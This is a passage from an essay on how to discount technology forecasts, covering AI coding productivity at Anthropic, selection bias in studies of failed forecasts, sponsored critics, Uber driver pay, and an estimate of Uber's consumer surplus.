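Still, AI's share of Anthropic's code rose from almost nothing to over 90% in about a year and a half. A software company that dismissed the forecast as hype would have made a worse mistake than one that believed it and acted a year too early. Google was also right that driverless cars were possible but predicted them too soon. The date in a capability forecast therefore often needs the largest discount, though the mathematical results show that capabilities can also arrive earlier than predicted.

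Even when a capability arrives, its benefit may be smaller than expected. According to 金融界, Anthropic reported in a filing that the code contributed per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Yet METR estimated that in October the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce four times as much, and Anthropic thought that was somewhat too high. Someone who knew only the code figure could easily have expected ten times the actual benefit.

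Amodei also gave the Council on Foreign Relations a forecast with a probability, which is rare. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within about two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do any task a person can do on a computer. The four years end in March 2029. If judges can agree by then on what counts as matching a Nobel laureate, anyone will be able to score the forecast.

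### Famous failures and sponsored critics

Researchers prefer to study famous disappointments, which may distort the table of cases considerably. If two accurate forecasts went unstudied for each of the five that failed outright, the true failure rate would be 5 in 16 instead of 5 in 6. The table is therefore a poor source for the starting belief in Bayes' rule. It is a better guide to which kinds of claim fail, unless researchers favor failures more strongly when studying forecasts than when studying statements about existing products. The transport record is less exposed to this problem because Flyvbjerg and colleagues chose projects that had usable data, though their sample was not random either.

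Critics of tech companies also have sponsors. Labour unions back the coalition that reported high injury rates at Amazon's robotic warehouses, and environmental groups paid for Joshi's review of AI's climate claims. We should apply the same test to critics and ask how likely they were to publish a claim if it were false. Critics who release their data, as Joshi did, deserve more belief because they take a greater risk if their claims are false.

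The midpoint between the two sides' estimates is not especially likely to be right. For Californian drivers, halfway between the industry's $37.40 an hour and the Berkeley researchers' $7.12 is $22.26, but the Berkeley data imply $13.60 to $16 with a moderate allowance for the cost of driving. The industry figure mostly measured gross pay for part of the working day, and averaging can't correct for that.

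### Benefits nobody forecast

A record of forecasts also leaves out benefits that companies never predicted. Uber's boldest forecasts were about traffic, but its passengers gained a convenient ride for less than they were willing to pay. Economists call the difference consumer surplus.

In *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016) used almost 50 million records of people opening the Uber app to estimate the value riders got from UberX beyond what they paid. At busy times Uber's software calculated a precise price increase but showed riders a rounded one, so people in nearly identical conditions sometimes saw different prices. The economists compared how many people booked at each price to estimate how much a ride was worth to them. They put the gain at $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015, or about $1.60 for every dollar riders spent.

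Two of the five economists worked for Uber, so the estimate isn't independent. It also leaves out the harm to everyone else on the road. But the method is sound, and even half of that sum would be a substantial benefit.

The traffic forecast was still wrong, even though riders gained. A city deciding whether to license Uber should count both the gain and the added delay, whatever the company predicted. The discount applies to what a company says about its product, and a product can be worth having even if its maker was wrong about why. Effects that a company didn't forecast can also be harmful. Amazon's executives pointed out that robots spare workers the walking, but didn't mention that total injuries might rise.
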